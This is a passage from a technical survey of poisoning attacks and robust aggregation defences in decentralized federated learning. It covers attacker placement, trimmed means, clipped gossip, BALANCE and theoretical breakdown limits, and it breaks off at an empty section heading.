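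Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, compute exposure directly from the averaging weights. Let $W$ be the matrix of these weights and $T$ the number of rounds. The entry $S_{ik}$ of $S = W + W^2 + \dots + W^T$ adds up how much of a change that node $k$ sends in every round has reached node $i$ by the end. For a set $B$ of $m$ attackers among $n$ nodes, the score is the honest nodes' average exposure:

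$$\Phi(B) = \frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{k \in B}\sum_{i \notin B} S_{ik} = \frac{1}{n-m}\Big(mT - \sum_{k \in B}\sum_{i \in B} S_{ik}\Big)$$

The second form holds when every node sends out the same total, $T$, as with the symmetric weights above. The attacker then does best by poisoning nodes that send as little as possible back to themselves and to each other. Both centrality and distance can therefore help, because a well-connected node passes its poison on quickly, and poisoned nodes that are far apart waste little of it on one another.

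Gabrielli and Tolomei searched for high-scoring sets of five attackers among 50 nodes on six kinds of graph. Training ran for 30 rounds on handwritten digits. The first four columns of numbers show the honest nodes' average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, and the last two show the success rate of a backdoor, in per cent.

| Graph | Random | Most links | Spread out | Highest exposure | Backdoor, random | Backdoor, highest exposure |
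| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ring of small cliques | 18.2 | 18.4 | 20.9 | 21.2 | 38.6 | 44.0 |
| Cliques with many cross-links | 19.8 | 19.9 | 20.7 | 20.8 | 41.4 | 45.3 |
| A few large hubs | 14.1 | 19.6 | 17.1 | 20.5 | 19.7 | 59.5 |
| Communities with uneven links | 16.1 | 20.6 | 16.5 | 21.3 | 27.2 | 64.7 |
| Dense core, sparse periphery | 13.1 | 19.3 | 17.1 | 20.8 | 17.0 | 60.6 |
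| Geometric | 15.2 | 15.3 | 18.4 | 20.6 | 32.3 | 48.9 |

The placement of poisoned nodes matters most where nodes differ greatly in their connections. When the network has a dense core, the best placement does 7.7 points more damage than a random one and makes the backdoor 3.6 times as successful. Where all nodes have similar positions, as in the cliques with many cross-links, the best placement does one point more damage than a random one, which is within the uncertainty of the five runs.

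On the geometric graphs, poisoning the nodes with the most links does no more damage than poisoning random ones. Poisoning the nodes with the highest eigenvector centrality does less, with a loss of only 9.1 points, in line with what Piaseczny and colleagues found. Cars with short-range radios form roughly this kind of network, so poisoning the well-connected cars listed in the vehicle study may have done little more damage than poisoning cars at random.

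### From altered models to altered data

The accuracy losses in these two studies don't transfer directly to data poisoning. Gabrielli and Tolomei's attackers add the same large vector to their model in every round, which is model poisoning. Piaseczny and colleagues' attackers train on altered data, but they also ignore their neighbours' models and recompute the alterations every round, so their attack falls between model poisoning and data poisoning. A node that follows the protocol with fixed poisoned data keeps averaging with honest neighbours, and its effect on them weakens as its model fits the poisoned data. Even in Piaseczny and colleagues' attack, larger alterations brought diminishing returns.

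The ranking of placements is more likely to carry over, since it depends mainly on how models spread. Gabrielli and Tolomei's backdoor results support this. The attackers planted the backdoor by altering 20% of their local training data, and placing them at the highest-exposure nodes was again more effective than placing them at random on all six graphs. But a backdoor has a different aim from denial of service, and neither study reports the error at one chosen target.

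Poisoning one central node can do less damage than spreading the same bad data across many nodes. *The Built-In Robustness of Decentralized Federated Averaging to Bad Data* describes experiments on a network of 50 nodes with a few hubs, in which the researchers replaced 90% of all handwritten nines with images that looked like fours but kept the label nine. The F1 score for fours fell from 0.99 to 0.93 when the largest hub held all the bad images, and to 0.64 when the 45 most central nodes shared them.

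The researchers attribute this to averaging, which stops any one node from dominating. That can't be the whole reason, because their averages are weighted by dataset size, and the hub had so many images that a node connected only to it would give the hub's model about 85% of the weight. The clean nines at the other 49 nodes probably mattered more. When the bad images were spread out, only five nodes had any clean nines. The researchers never put the bad images on a poorly connected node, so the experiment doesn't test whether the hub's position made a difference.

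### Which nodes to protect first

A defender who knows the graph can compute the same exposure scores as the attacker. Piaseczny and colleagues suggest concentrating monitoring where an attacker could do the most damage. They also propose bait nodes, which look attractive to an attacker but take no part in the exchange of models. They did not test either idea, and both seem most promising on graphs with hubs or a dense core. Where all nodes have similar positions, guarding a few leaves the attacker with others that are almost as good to poison.

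To protect one target $i$, the defender needs a different ranking. The target's exposure is the sum of $S_{ik}$ over the attackers $k$, so the most dangerous nodes are those with the largest entries in row $i$. These are often close neighbours that have little effect on the network as a whole. If the target has only one link, the node at the other end is the first one to check, even if it ranks low for the whole network. In the hub experiment, nodes with at least one clean neighbour did better than the network average, so adding a link to a trustworthy node may also help protect the target.

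The target can also measure what each neighbour is doing to it. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DICE*, derive a score that node $k$ can compute for its neighbour $j$. Apart from a factor that is the same for all neighbours, it is

$$-\eta\, W_{kj}\, \nabla L_j^T\, \nabla L_k^{\text{val}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of a training step, $\nabla L_j$ the gradient of the neighbour's training loss and $\nabla L_k^{\text{val}}$ the gradient of the node's own loss on clean validation data. A positive score means the neighbour's latest step raises the node's validation loss. Zhu and colleagues tested the score in a network of 32 nodes, where a node had five neighbours and one of them trained on randomly flipped labels. In most cases that neighbour's score stood out. Computing the score requires the neighbour's gradient, which the node can reconstruct from the models it receives. The score covers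 only direct neighbours.

Defences also need testing against well-placed attackers. Gabrielli and Tolomei repeated a published test of BALANCE, a rule that makes each node ignore models too different from its own, with four attackers among 20 nodes. On a random graph, the backdoor succeeded 39% of the time with the attackers in their original positions and 99.8% of the time with them in the positions of highest exposure. On a ring, the same change raised the success rate from 16% to 82%.

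Exposure scores become less useful to both attackers and defenders when the graph changes. Piaseczny and colleagues removed random nodes and links after the attacker had chosen which nodes to poison. On geometric graphs, the honest nodes' final accuracy under their second method rose from 21.9% with few failures to 27.6% with many. On graphs with hubs, randomly chosen attackers did the most lasting damage in all but the mildest setting. In a network of moving cars, a defender would have to update the ranking as the links change, but could compute a score from the models a car has just received without knowing the graph.

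## Trimming, clipping and checking what neighbours send

A node usually can't control which of its neighbours an attacker compromises, but it can choose how to combine the models it receives. It can discard extreme values (trimming), limit how far each neighbour moves its model (clipping), or test each received model on its own data before using it. Trimming and clipping work only while most of the received models come from honest neighbours. Testing doesn't need an honest majority, but it can exclude honest neighbours whose data differ from the node's own.

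### Nine values, three of them poisoned

Suppose a node combines nine models, including its own, and each model is a single number. Six are honest, with values −2, −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1, and their mean is −0.33. The other three come from compromised nodes and all equal 10. The plain mean of the nine is 3.11, which is larger than any honest value.

A trimmed mean that discards three values from each end keeps 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.67. The median, the middle value in sorted order, is 1. Both are higher than the honest mean because trimming the low end removes honest values. If the node trims only one value from each end, two of the 10s remain and the result is 2.86.

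When the node discards at least as many values from each end as there are poisoned ones, the result lies between the lowest and highest honest values. A poisoned value above that range is discarded, because there are too few other poisoned values above it to fill the discarded places. Raising the three 10s to 1,000 changes neither the trimmed mean nor the median, while the plain mean rises to 333. Lowering them to 1 also leaves the trimmed mean and the median unchanged, so the attacker can do the same damage with values that look honest.

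This protection fails once poisoned values outnumber honest ones. The table also includes a case in which the attacker sends seven 10s alongside the same six honest values.

| Rule | 3 of 9 poisoned | 7 of 13 poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain mean | 3.11 | 5.23 |
| Trimmed mean, three from each end | 0.67 | 6.00 |
| Median | 1 | 10 |
| Clipping at distance 1, one round | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Testing on the node's own data | −0.33 | −0.33 |

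With seven poisoned values, the median is a poisoned value, and both robust rules do worse than the plain mean. Trimming more makes the result worse, because discarding six values from each end leaves a single 10.

The last two rows are for a node whose own model is 0. Clipping moves any value more than 1 away from the node's own to a distance of exactly 1, so each 10 counts as 1. Clipping looks more effective after a single round than it is over many. If the other nodes kept sending the same values and the node did no training of its own, its model would settle at 1 in the first case and reach 9 after about 50 rounds in the second. Training on clean data between rounds would limit this drift.

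The result in the testing row depends on poisoned models doing visibly worse on the node's data. If the node's labels average 0, a model of 10 adds 100 to the mean squared error, while the honest models add at most 4. The node can then discard every model of 10, however many there are.

### A limit on each sender's pull

For models with many parameters, a node can take the median of each parameter separately. This coordinate-wise median may differ from every model the neighbours sent. For example, the median of the models (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0, 0), although the parameters of each model add up to 1.

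The geometric median treats each model as a whole. It is the point $z$ with the smallest total distance to the received models $w_1, \dots, w_n$, which in this example is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Unless $z$ coincides with one of the models, it satisfies

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{w_k - z}{\|w_k - z\|_2} = 0$$

Each term is a vector of length one, so every sender pulls on $z$ equally, however far away its model is. With the mean, the pull is proportional to the distance.

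A short calculation shows how well this resists a minority. Suppose that $b$ of the $n$ models are poisoned and that all honest models lie within a distance $r$ of some centre. If $z$ is at a distance $D > r$ from the centre, each honest model pulls it back with a force of at least $\sqrt{1 - r^2/D^2}$. The poisoned models can supply at most $b$ units of force in the other direction, so the forces can balance only if

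$$D \le r\,\frac{n-b}{\sqrt{n(n-2b)}}$$

The geometric median stays within $1.15r$ of the centre when three of nine models are poisoned, and within $1.67r$ when four are. This limit grows without bound as the poisoned share approaches one half.

The same idea can protect a node whose own labels an attacker has altered. Under squared loss, each data point pulls on the parameters in proportion to its error. Under absolute-error loss, $|y - w^T x|$, the pull depends on $x$ but not on the size of the error. For example, suppose a weather station predicts a single temperature for June from ten days of data. Nine labels lie between 14 and 18 degrees and average 16, but an attacker has changed the tenth to 500. Minimising squared loss gives the mean, 64.4 degrees. Minimising absolute error gives the median, which stays between 14 and 18.

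When the data are clean and the noise is normally distributed, the median, which minimizes absolute error, needs about 57% more data than the mean for the same precision. The Huber loss is a common compromise that matches squared loss for small errors and caps the influence of large ones. Neither absolute error nor the Huber loss helps much against poisoned features, because a data point with an enormous $x$ still has an enormous influence.

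GTVMin could limit the pull of neighbours in the same way if its penalty used the distance between two models instead of the squared distance. The squared distance makes a neighbour pull harder the further its model is from the node's. With the change, no neighbour could pull harder than $\alpha$ times the weight of the shared edge. If the node's local loss is also strongly convex, with curvature of at least $\mu$ in every direction, compromised neighbours with a total edge weight of $A$ could directly shift its model by at most $\alpha A/\mu$. They could shift it further through honest nodes in between.

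### Clipping without cutting the network

On a sparse graph, discarding unusual models can do harm even when nobody is attacking. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, trained a digit recogniser on a dumbbell graph, two tightly connected groups joined by a single edge. One group had only the digits 0 to 4 and the other had 5 to 9. With the trimmed mean or the geometric median, the first group's averaged model reached only 50% accuracy, because the one model from the other group always looked like an outlier.

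That accuracy covers all ten digits. A target whose own validation data contained only 0 to 4 might not have noticed the loss.

He and colleagues propose clipping instead of discarding. "Gossip" is the usual name for repeated averaging between neighbours. In clipped gossip, node $i$ computes

$$x_i^{t+1} = \sum_j W_{ij}\left(x_i^t + \operatorname{clip}(x_j^t - x_i^t,\ \tau_i)\right)$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the averaging weight and the clip function shortens any difference longer than $\tau_i$ to exactly that length. A distant model still counts, but its influence in one round is at most $W_{ij}\tau_i$. On the dumbbell graph, this matched ordinary averaging.

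The guarantee for clipped gossip depends on two numbers. The first, $\delta_{\max}$, is the largest total weight that any honest node gives to compromised neighbours. When every node weights its neighbourhood equally, this equals the local contamination rate. The second, $\gamma$, measures how quickly the honest nodes would agree if they averaged only among themselves. It ranges from 0 for a disconnected network to 1 for a fully connected one.

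One round of clipped gossip multiplies the honest nodes' average squared distance from their mean by at most

$$\left(1 - \gamma + c\sqrt{\delta_{\max}}\right)^2$$

for some constant $c$. The guarantee of progress disappears once $\delta_{\max}$ reaches $\gamma^2/c^2$, so halving $\gamma$ cuts the tolerable contamination to a quarter. Adding a single random edge between the two halves of the dumbbell raised $\gamma$ from 0.0154 to 0.0286. By this formula, that one edge more than triples the contamination the network can tolerate. However, the trimmed mean and the geometric median remained stuck at 50% accuracy after the edge was in place.

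During training, the remaining error also grows with the differences between honest nodes' data, because these differences make poison harder to detect. He and colleagues tested two other small graphs with two attackers each and found that clipped gossip performed best overall, followed by the geometric median. Label flipping was the only data-poisoning attack they tested.

### How much contamination a graph can tolerate

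No rule can protect every network, even from a single malicious node. Lie He and colleagues show this with a thought experiment. Two groups of nodes, A and B, are joined by one edge, and a malicious node has an edge to each group. Every node in A holds the value 0, and the honest nodes want to find their average.

In one version, B also holds 0, and the malicious node pretends to be the link to a third group that holds 1. In the other, B holds 1 and the invented group holds 0. The nodes in A receive the same messages in both versions, so they give the same answer. The correct average is 0 in the first version and 0.5 in the second, so that answer is wrong in at least one of them.

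The trick requires a node that can invent messages from a whole group. A node that follows the training protocol on poisoned data cannot do this, so the argument does not rule out a complete defence against data poisoning.

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, turn the limit into a simple condition. Let $b$ be the largest total edge weight between an honest node and its malicious neighbours, and let $\lambda_2$ be the second-smallest Laplacian eigenvalue of the graph that remains after removing the malicious nodes. An algorithm counts as robust if one use of it brings the honest nodes closer, on average, to their original mean. No algorithm can guarantee this for all graphs with given values of $b$ and $\lambda_2$ unless

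$$2b < \lambda_2$$

Their own clipping rule has a guarantee when $4b < \lambda_2$. In a fully connected network with equal weights, this means that fewer than a fifth of the nodes are malicious, while the first condition means that fewer than a third are.

The rule also gives a node a practical way to choose the clipping distance, which is to set it so that neighbours with a total weight of $2b$ are at least that far away. Gaucher and colleagues point out that the guarantee for clipped gossip, by contrast, assumes a clipping distance that a node could compute only if it knew which neighbours were honest. In the example with nine values, $b$ is 3, so the clipping distance is the sixth-largest distance from the node's own value, which is 1, as used in the table. No guarantee covers that example, because three out of nine is exactly a third.

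Two ten-node networks, each with one malicious node and edges of weight 1, show how much the graph matters. If every pair of nodes shares an edge, $\lambda_2$ for the nine honest nodes is 9 and $b$ is 1, so both conditions hold easily. In the fan graph, where the nine honest nodes form a line, $b$ is still 1, but $\lambda_2$ is 0.12, far below the 2 that any guarantee of this kind requires.

The theorem shows that some graph with these values of $b$ and $\lambda_2$ defeats any given algorithm, but it doesn't prove that every defence fails on the fan graph. Gaucher and colleagues note that other measures of the graph might allow better guarantees for particular networks.

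Even where the guarantee holds, it can be weak. In the fully connected network of ten, one exchange reduces the honest nodes' average squared distance from their original mean to at most 4/9 of its starting value. Repeated exchanges bring the nodes into agreement, but the attacker can shift the agreed value a little each time. The proven limit on the total shift, in squared distance, is 5.8 times the honest nodes' original spread.

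These guarantees hold even against attackers who know everything and send different models to different neighbours, so they also cover data poisoning. But they apply only to an average over honest nodes, so one badly placed target could still account for most of the remaining error.

### Testing models on local data

Li and colleagues' earlier rule for multi-task networks weights neighbours by their loss on the node's own data. *A Secure Aggregation Protocol for Decentralized Federated Learning* (Baltensperger, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Zurich, builds a similar test into a defence called Sentinel. The node first rejects models that point in a very different direction from its own. It then measures each remaining model's loss on a small held-out dataset, and finally scales down models with unusually large parameters.

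If $\ell_i$ is the average loss of the node's own model so far and $\ell_j$ that of neighbour $j$, the neighbour gets the weight

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(\ell_j - \ell_i,\, 0)}{\ell_i}\right)$$

or zero if this falls below a threshold. A neighbour with twice the node's own loss has a weight of 0.37 before thresholding. The rule becomes stricter as the node's own model improves, because the same gap in loss is then a larger multiple of $\ell_i$. Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues (2025), in *FLAegis*, object that Sentinel has not had thorough testing against advanced attacks. Their own defence sorts clients into two groups and treats the smaller one as suspect, so it depends on an honest majority.

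*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea at a server with trusted data. The server computes the loss of every model it receives, splits the losses into a low and a high group, and averages only the models in the low group. This method needs just one honest client besides the server. In tests with ten clients and attacks that included label flipping, it did better than the mean, the trimmed mean, the median and Krum. However, the server splits the losses into two groups even when nobody is attacking, so it may discard models from honest clients with unusual data.

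### BALANCE and the worst honest node

Most studies of defences report an average over nodes. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead reports the highest test error among honest nodes. No honest target had a higher error, which makes the paper's results unusually useful here.

Their defence, BALANCE, uses the node's data indirectly, by comparing each received model with the one the node has just trained. In round $t$ of $T$, node $i$ accepts the model of neighbour $j$ only if

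$$\|w^{(i)} - w^{(j)}\|_2 \le 0.3\, e^{-t/T}\, \|w^{(i)}\|_2$$

The permitted distance starts at 30% of the length of the node's own parameter vector and shrinks to 11% by the end. The node then averages its own model with the mean of the accepted ones. This method doesn't require the number of malicious neighbours, which Krum and the trimmed mean were given in these tests.

The main experiment used handwritten digits and a network of 20 nodes, four of them malicious. Each node had ten neighbours. The table gives the error at the worst honest node, in per cent, averaged over ten runs. Label flipping and the "feature" attack, which corrupts the inputs, are data-poisoning attacks. The last column gives results for a model-poisoning attack designed to defeat the trimmed mean.

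| Rule | No attack | Label flipping | Feature attack | Attack on trimmed mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain mean | 10 | 10 | 90 | 91 |
| Trimmed mean | 11 | 12 | 49 | 81 |
| Median | 14 | 14 | 45 | 63 |
| Krum | 10 | 12 | 90 | 15 |
| UBAR | 14 | 14 | 90 | 14 |
| Clipping | 10 | 10 | 10 | 91 |
| BALANCE | 10 | 10 | 11 | 11 |

A node that trained alone had an error of up to 29%, so under the feature attack, a node using the trimmed mean or the median would have had a lower error if it had left the network. A model that guesses at random among ten digits has an error of 90%.

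Label flipping had almost no effect here, even on the plain mean, so that column is weak evidence of how well the defences work. The feature attack shows that data poisoning can still ruin every model in a network when a fifth of the nodes are compromised.

Testing neighbours' models on local data can fail, as it did with UBAR. UBAR first picks the nearest neighbours and then keeps those with a lower loss than the node's own model, yet the feature attack raised its error to 90% when only 10% of the nodes were malicious.

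The clipping results may not fairly represent clipped gossip, which shortens the difference between a received model and the node's own. Fang and colleagues describe the rule they tested as shortening any received model that is longer than the node's own, so a model of the same length that points the opposite way would pass unchanged.

The older rules' results varied across the other datasets. On pictures of clothing, the feature attack raised the error to 90% with the mean, the trimmed mean, the median and clipping, but only to 17% with BALANCE. On motion data from 30 phones, with a simpler model, the trimmed mean held the error to 6% and BALANCE to 4%.

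Unstable connections also make the older rules less accurate. When each node had a 20% chance of dropping out of a round, the trimmed mean's error on the digits rose from 11% to 27% without any attack, and from 49% to 90% under the feature attack. BALANCE's error stayed at 12% or below. This matters for networks with unstable links, such as the moving cars.

Fang and colleagues also varied the share of malicious nodes on the digit data from zero to 80%. With BALANCE, the worst error was 10% when no nodes were malicious and at most 11% when a fifth were, under all the attacks in the main experiment. They report that BALANCE was the only method to withstand 50% malicious nodes, and that it withstood 80% even under an attack designed to defeat it.

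With 16 of 20 nodes malicious, an honest node has fewer than two honest neighbours on average. Even if it rejected all the poison, its error should therefore rise from 10% towards the 29% of a node that trains alone.

The theory behind BALANCE adds little to this evidence because its bound is loose. For strongly convex losses, Fang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the excess loss at every honest node, assuming that the honest nodes stay connected and have similar data. Let $\rho$ be the largest gradient norm and $\psi$ the largest model norm. With the distance and averaging settings used in the experiments, this bound is at least $1.2\rho\psi$. Convexity alone already keeps the excess loss below $2\rho\psi$ if the best model's norm is at most $\psi$.

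### Attacks fitted to the defence

An attacker who knows the rule can design models that get past it. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) showed this for four robust rules, including Krum, the trimmed mean and the median. In each round, the attacker estimates which way the combined model would move without an attack, then chooses models that will pass the rule and push the combined model the other way. These small pushes add up over many rounds. On handwritten digits, the attack raised the error under Krum from 11% to 75%.

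This doesn't contradict the proofs for those rules. For strongly convex losses, with $c$ of $m$ clients compromised and $n$ data points each, the error of a trimmed mean that removes enough values is of the order of

$$\frac{c}{m\sqrt n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}}$$

up to constants and logarithms. The formula describes how the error shrinks as the datasets grow, but a constant of 100 satisfies it as well as a constant of 1. An attack can therefore multiply the error in practice without breaking the guarantee.

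The same paper tested two defences that use validation data, one rejecting models that raise the error and the other rejecting models that raise the loss. Rejection by loss worked better. It stopped the attack built for the trimmed mean but not the one built for Krum, which is another reason not to treat validation data as a complete defence.

Attacks often work best against the rule they were made for. In the BALANCE experiments, the attack on the trimmed mean raised that rule's error from 11% to 81% but Krum's only from 10% to 15%. The attack's effects can also last. When it stopped halfway through training, the worst node using the median still had an error of 55% after 1,000 clean rounds. Tolpegin and colleagues, by contrast, saw models recover soon after label flipping stopped.

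Gaucher and colleagues later designed an attack that pushes the two most weakly connected parts of a network in opposite directions. It disrupted clipped gossip more than older attacks did, but their own clipping rule resisted it well. Gabrielli and Tolomei's backdoor test showed that BALANCE can fail against well-placed attackers. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes modern attacks as explicitly optimised to pass common defences, either by staying close to honest updates or by exploiting a particular rule.

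Nearly all these attacks are model poisoning. A node that trains honestly on poisoned data cannot adjust its parameters in every round to stay just inside a threshold. In 2019, Fang and colleagues found that label flipping and a stronger, computed form of data poisoning had only limited success against the robust rules. The main exception among these results is the feature attack, which succeeded against BALANCE's competitors without being tailored to any of them.

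## When the plain average does better than robust rules

Robust rules discard or shorten unusual models, including some from honest nodes with unusual data. Against label flipping, this can do more harm than good. Peng and colleagues looked for the conditions under which a weighted mean beats robust rules on a network.

In a small first test, Peng and colleagues gave each of ten nodes images of only one handwritten digit and poisoned one node by relabelling its digit $b$ as $9-b$. All nodes trained a softmax regression. Peng and colleagues then averaged the nine honest nodes' models into one and measured its accuracy.

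The test used two networks, the two-castle graph and the fan graph. The two-castle graph is dense, with two tightly connected groups and many links between them. Any honest node next to the poisoned one has at least nine of the ten nodes in its neighbourhood, counting itself. The fan graph is much sparser, with a line of honest nodes around a poisoned hub. The weighted mean, using the symmetric weights that give every node equal long-run influence, did well on both networks, while five robust rules did far worse than it on the fan graph.

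The rules were the trimmed mean, clipped gossip, centred clipping (which clips distances from a chosen starting point), FABA and IOS. FABA repeatedly discards the model farthest from the average of those that remain. Wu, Chen and Ling (2022) introduced IOS, a version of FABA for networks, in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules*.

A robust rule has little to gain in this test. If the poisoned node has all the 2s and labels them 7, even a perfect filter would leave the model with no correctly labelled 2s to train on. With the mean, the model learns to classify 2s as 7s but should still recognise the other nine digits. Either way, accuracy ends up about ten points lower than if the node had labelled its 2s correctly. But if a robust rule excludes an honest node, the model loses its only source of another digit.

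### How far a gradient can stray

The theory uses two limits. Let $L$ be the average loss of the honest nodes. For any parameters $w$,

$$\max_{i\ \text{honest}} \|\nabla L_i(w) - \nabla L(w)\| \le \xi, \qquad \max_{i\ \text{poisoned}} \|\nabla \tilde L_i(w) - \nabla L(w)\| \le A$$

The number $\xi$ (xi) limits how much honest nodes differ from their average, and $A$ limits how far poisoned gradients stray from it.

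In softmax regression, each class $k$ has its own parameter vector. For an example with features $a$ and label $b$, gradient descent moves that vector in the direction

$$\left(\mathbf 1\{b=k\} - p_k\right) a$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the model currently gives to class $k$, and the indicator $\mathbf 1\{b=k\}$ is 1 if the label is $k$ and 0 otherwise. The label affects only the indicator, so the bracket always stays between −1 and 1. Replacing one label with another changes the example's gradient by exactly $\sqrt2\,\|a\|$, whichever wrong label the attacker picks. Flipping every label at a node therefore changes its gradient by at most $\sqrt2$ times the average length of its feature vectors, and $A$ is finite.

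In model poisoning, $A$ has no limit because the attacker can send anything. Poisoned features can also make $A$ as large as the attacker likes, unless the training software rejects values outside a fixed range. With that check, $A$ stays finite for softmax regression even if the attacker alters both images and labels, though it may be larger than if the attacker alters only the labels.

With squared loss, the gradient grows without limit as the parameters grow, so in general neither $\xi$ nor $A$ is finite, even if every label is plausible. The theory therefore doesn't explain why trimming made the hot-patch attack on the weather model more damaging.

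The case for the mean requires $A$ to be at most about as large as $\xi$. Peng, Li and colleagues had studied the same question for systems with a server in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024). For $K$ classes and non-negative features, they prove that $A$ is at most $2\sqrt K$ times the length of the longest average feature vector at any node. If each of $R$ honest nodes has a class of its own, $\xi$ is at least $(1-1/R)(1-1/K)$ times the length of the longest such vector among the honest nodes.

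With nine honest nodes and ten digits, these factors are 6.3 and 0.8. If poisoned and honest images are similarly bright, the proof allows $A$ to be nearly eight times $\xi$. The values of $A$ and $\xi$ measured during training were much closer together. As the classes became more separated, $\xi$ rose, and it came close to $A$ when each node had its own digit.

### What a robust rule has to ignore

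Suppose nine of ten nodes send the number 0 and one sends 1. If the node that sent 1 is poisoned, the average over the honest nodes is 0. If that node is honest and one of the others is poisoned, the average is 1/9. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so no rule can return the correct average in both.

| Rule | Output | Error if the 1 is poisoned | Error if a 0 is poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
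| Trimmed mean, one from each end | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Plain mean | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Best compromise | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 |

When the attacker can send a value no larger than 1, the mean has a slightly smaller worst-case error than the trimmed mean. If the attacker can send 1,000, the mean can be off by 100, because its error grows with the poisoned value. The trimmed mean's error depends instead on how much the honest values differ, so it never exceeds 0.11 as long as they lie between 0 and 1.

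Peng and colleagues define a robust rule by its error relative to the spread of the honest messages. If $\bar y$ is the honest average, the rule's output must satisfy

$$\|\text{output} - \bar y\| \le \rho\, \max_{i\ \text{honest}} \|y_i - \bar y\|$$

for some fixed $\rho$ (rho), called the contraction constant. On a network, the inequality applies to each honest node's neighbourhood, and $\bar y$ may be a weighted average of the honest models there. The constant grows with the local contamination rate $\delta_{\max}$. Up to constant factors, it is

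- $\delta_{\max}/(1-2\delta_{\max})$ for the trimmed mean;
- $\delta_{\max}/(1-3\delta_{\max})$ for FABA and IOS;
- $\sqrt{\delta_{\max}}$ for centred clipping;
- $\sqrt{\delta_{\max}(1-\delta_{\max})}$ for clipped gossip.

FABA and IOS lose their guarantee when a third of a neighbourhood is poisoned, and the trimmed mean loses its guarantee when half is. In the server setting, every rule's constant is at least the smaller of $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ and 1, where $\delta$ is the poisoned share of all nodes.

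The plain mean has a simpler limit. It differs from the honest average by $\delta$ times the distance between the poisoned and honest averages, which for gradients is at most $\delta A$. The server paper by Peng and colleagues includes exact constants for three robust rules. For ten nodes and a model with many parameters, they give these limits on the error in the combined gradient:

| Poisoned nodes | Plain mean | FABA | Trimmed mean | Centred clipping |
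| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 10 | 0.10 $A$ | 0.29 $\xi$ | 1.13 $\xi$ | 1.55 $\xi$ |
| 2 of 10 | 0.20 $A$ | 1.00 $\xi$ | 2.83 $\xi$ | 2.19 $\xi$ |
| 3 of 10 | 0.30 $A$ | 6.00 $\xi$ | 5.95 $\xi$ | 2.68 $\xi$ |

With one poisoned node, the mean has a better guarantee than FABA as long as $A$ is less than 2.9 times $\xi$. But these guarantees are upper limits, and some are very loose. Any factor above 1 is worse than the server could guarantee by using the gradient of a single node it knew to be honest.

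### Error bounds on a network

The weighted mean is easy to analyse because averaging with symmetric weights never changes the average of all the models. If the models are nearly equal, that average moves along the mean of all $W$ local gradients, which differs from the honest gradient by

$$\frac1W \sum_{i} \nabla \hat L_i(w) - \nabla L(w) = \delta\left(\bar g_{\text{poisoned}} - \nabla L(w)\right)$$

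Here $\hat L_i$ is the loss that node $i$ actually trains on, $\bar g_{\text{poisoned}}$ is the average gradient of the poisoned nodes, and $\delta$ is the global contamination rate. The difference is at most $\delta A$, wherever the poisoned nodes sit. Peng and colleagues measure the remaining error by the squared gradient of the honest loss at the honest nodes' average model, which would be zero at the best model. After long training, they prove that it is at most of the order

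$$\delta^2 A^2$$

They call this result topology-independent. The network's shape still affects training time, because models converge toward each other more slowly on a poorly connected graph.

For robust rules, the corresponding bound is

$$\left(\frac{\rho^2}{(1-\lambda-4\rho)^2} + \beta^2\right)\xi^2, \qquad \text{provided that } \lambda + 4\rho < 1$$

The number $\beta$ measures how unequally the rule treats honest nodes in the long run, and it is zero for clipped gossip and IOS. Wu and colleagues had identified such unequal treatment as a major problem when rules designed for a server run on a network. The number $\lambda$ measures how far honest nodes remain from full agreement after one round of averaging among themselves.

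The condition on $\lambda$ and $\rho$ is very strict. Suppose an honest node has $s$ of the $R$ honest nodes in its neighbourhood, counting itself. If honest nodes have equal long-run influence, the definition of $\lambda$ implies that

$$\lambda \ge 2\left(1 - \frac sR\right)$$

The condition therefore fails unless every honest node has more than half of all honest nodes in its neighbourhood. A node at the end of the fan has only two of the nine honest nodes in its neighbourhood, so $\lambda$ is at least 1.56. Even when all honest nodes are connected to each other and $\lambda$ is zero, $\rho$ must be below a quarter. With the constants in the table above, FABA, the trimmed mean and centred clipping all fail to meet this limit when just one node in ten is poisoned.

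A rule can still work without a guarantee. The guarantee for clipped gossip in He et al., for instance, doesn't require each honest node to be connected to most of the others.

Peng and colleagues also prove lower bounds, which describe damage that some set of local losses and some network will cause. For the trimmed mean, FABA and IOS, the worst-case squared gradient is at least

$$\tfrac18\,\delta_{\max}^2 \min\{A^2, \xi^2\}$$

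and for the weighted mean it is at least the same expression with $\delta$ in place of $\delta_{\max}$. The bound for robust rules covers only those that return the honest model exactly whenever the honest models are identical and in the majority. Clipping rules do not qualify, because a clipped poisoned model still shifts the result a little.

When $A$ and $\xi$ are of similar size, the error is therefore of the order $\delta^2\xi^2$ for the weighted mean and $\delta_{\max}^2\xi^2$ for the best robust rule. Doubling the contamination rate ($\delta$ or $\delta_{\max}$) quadruples the corresponding error.

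### Dense, broken and sparse networks

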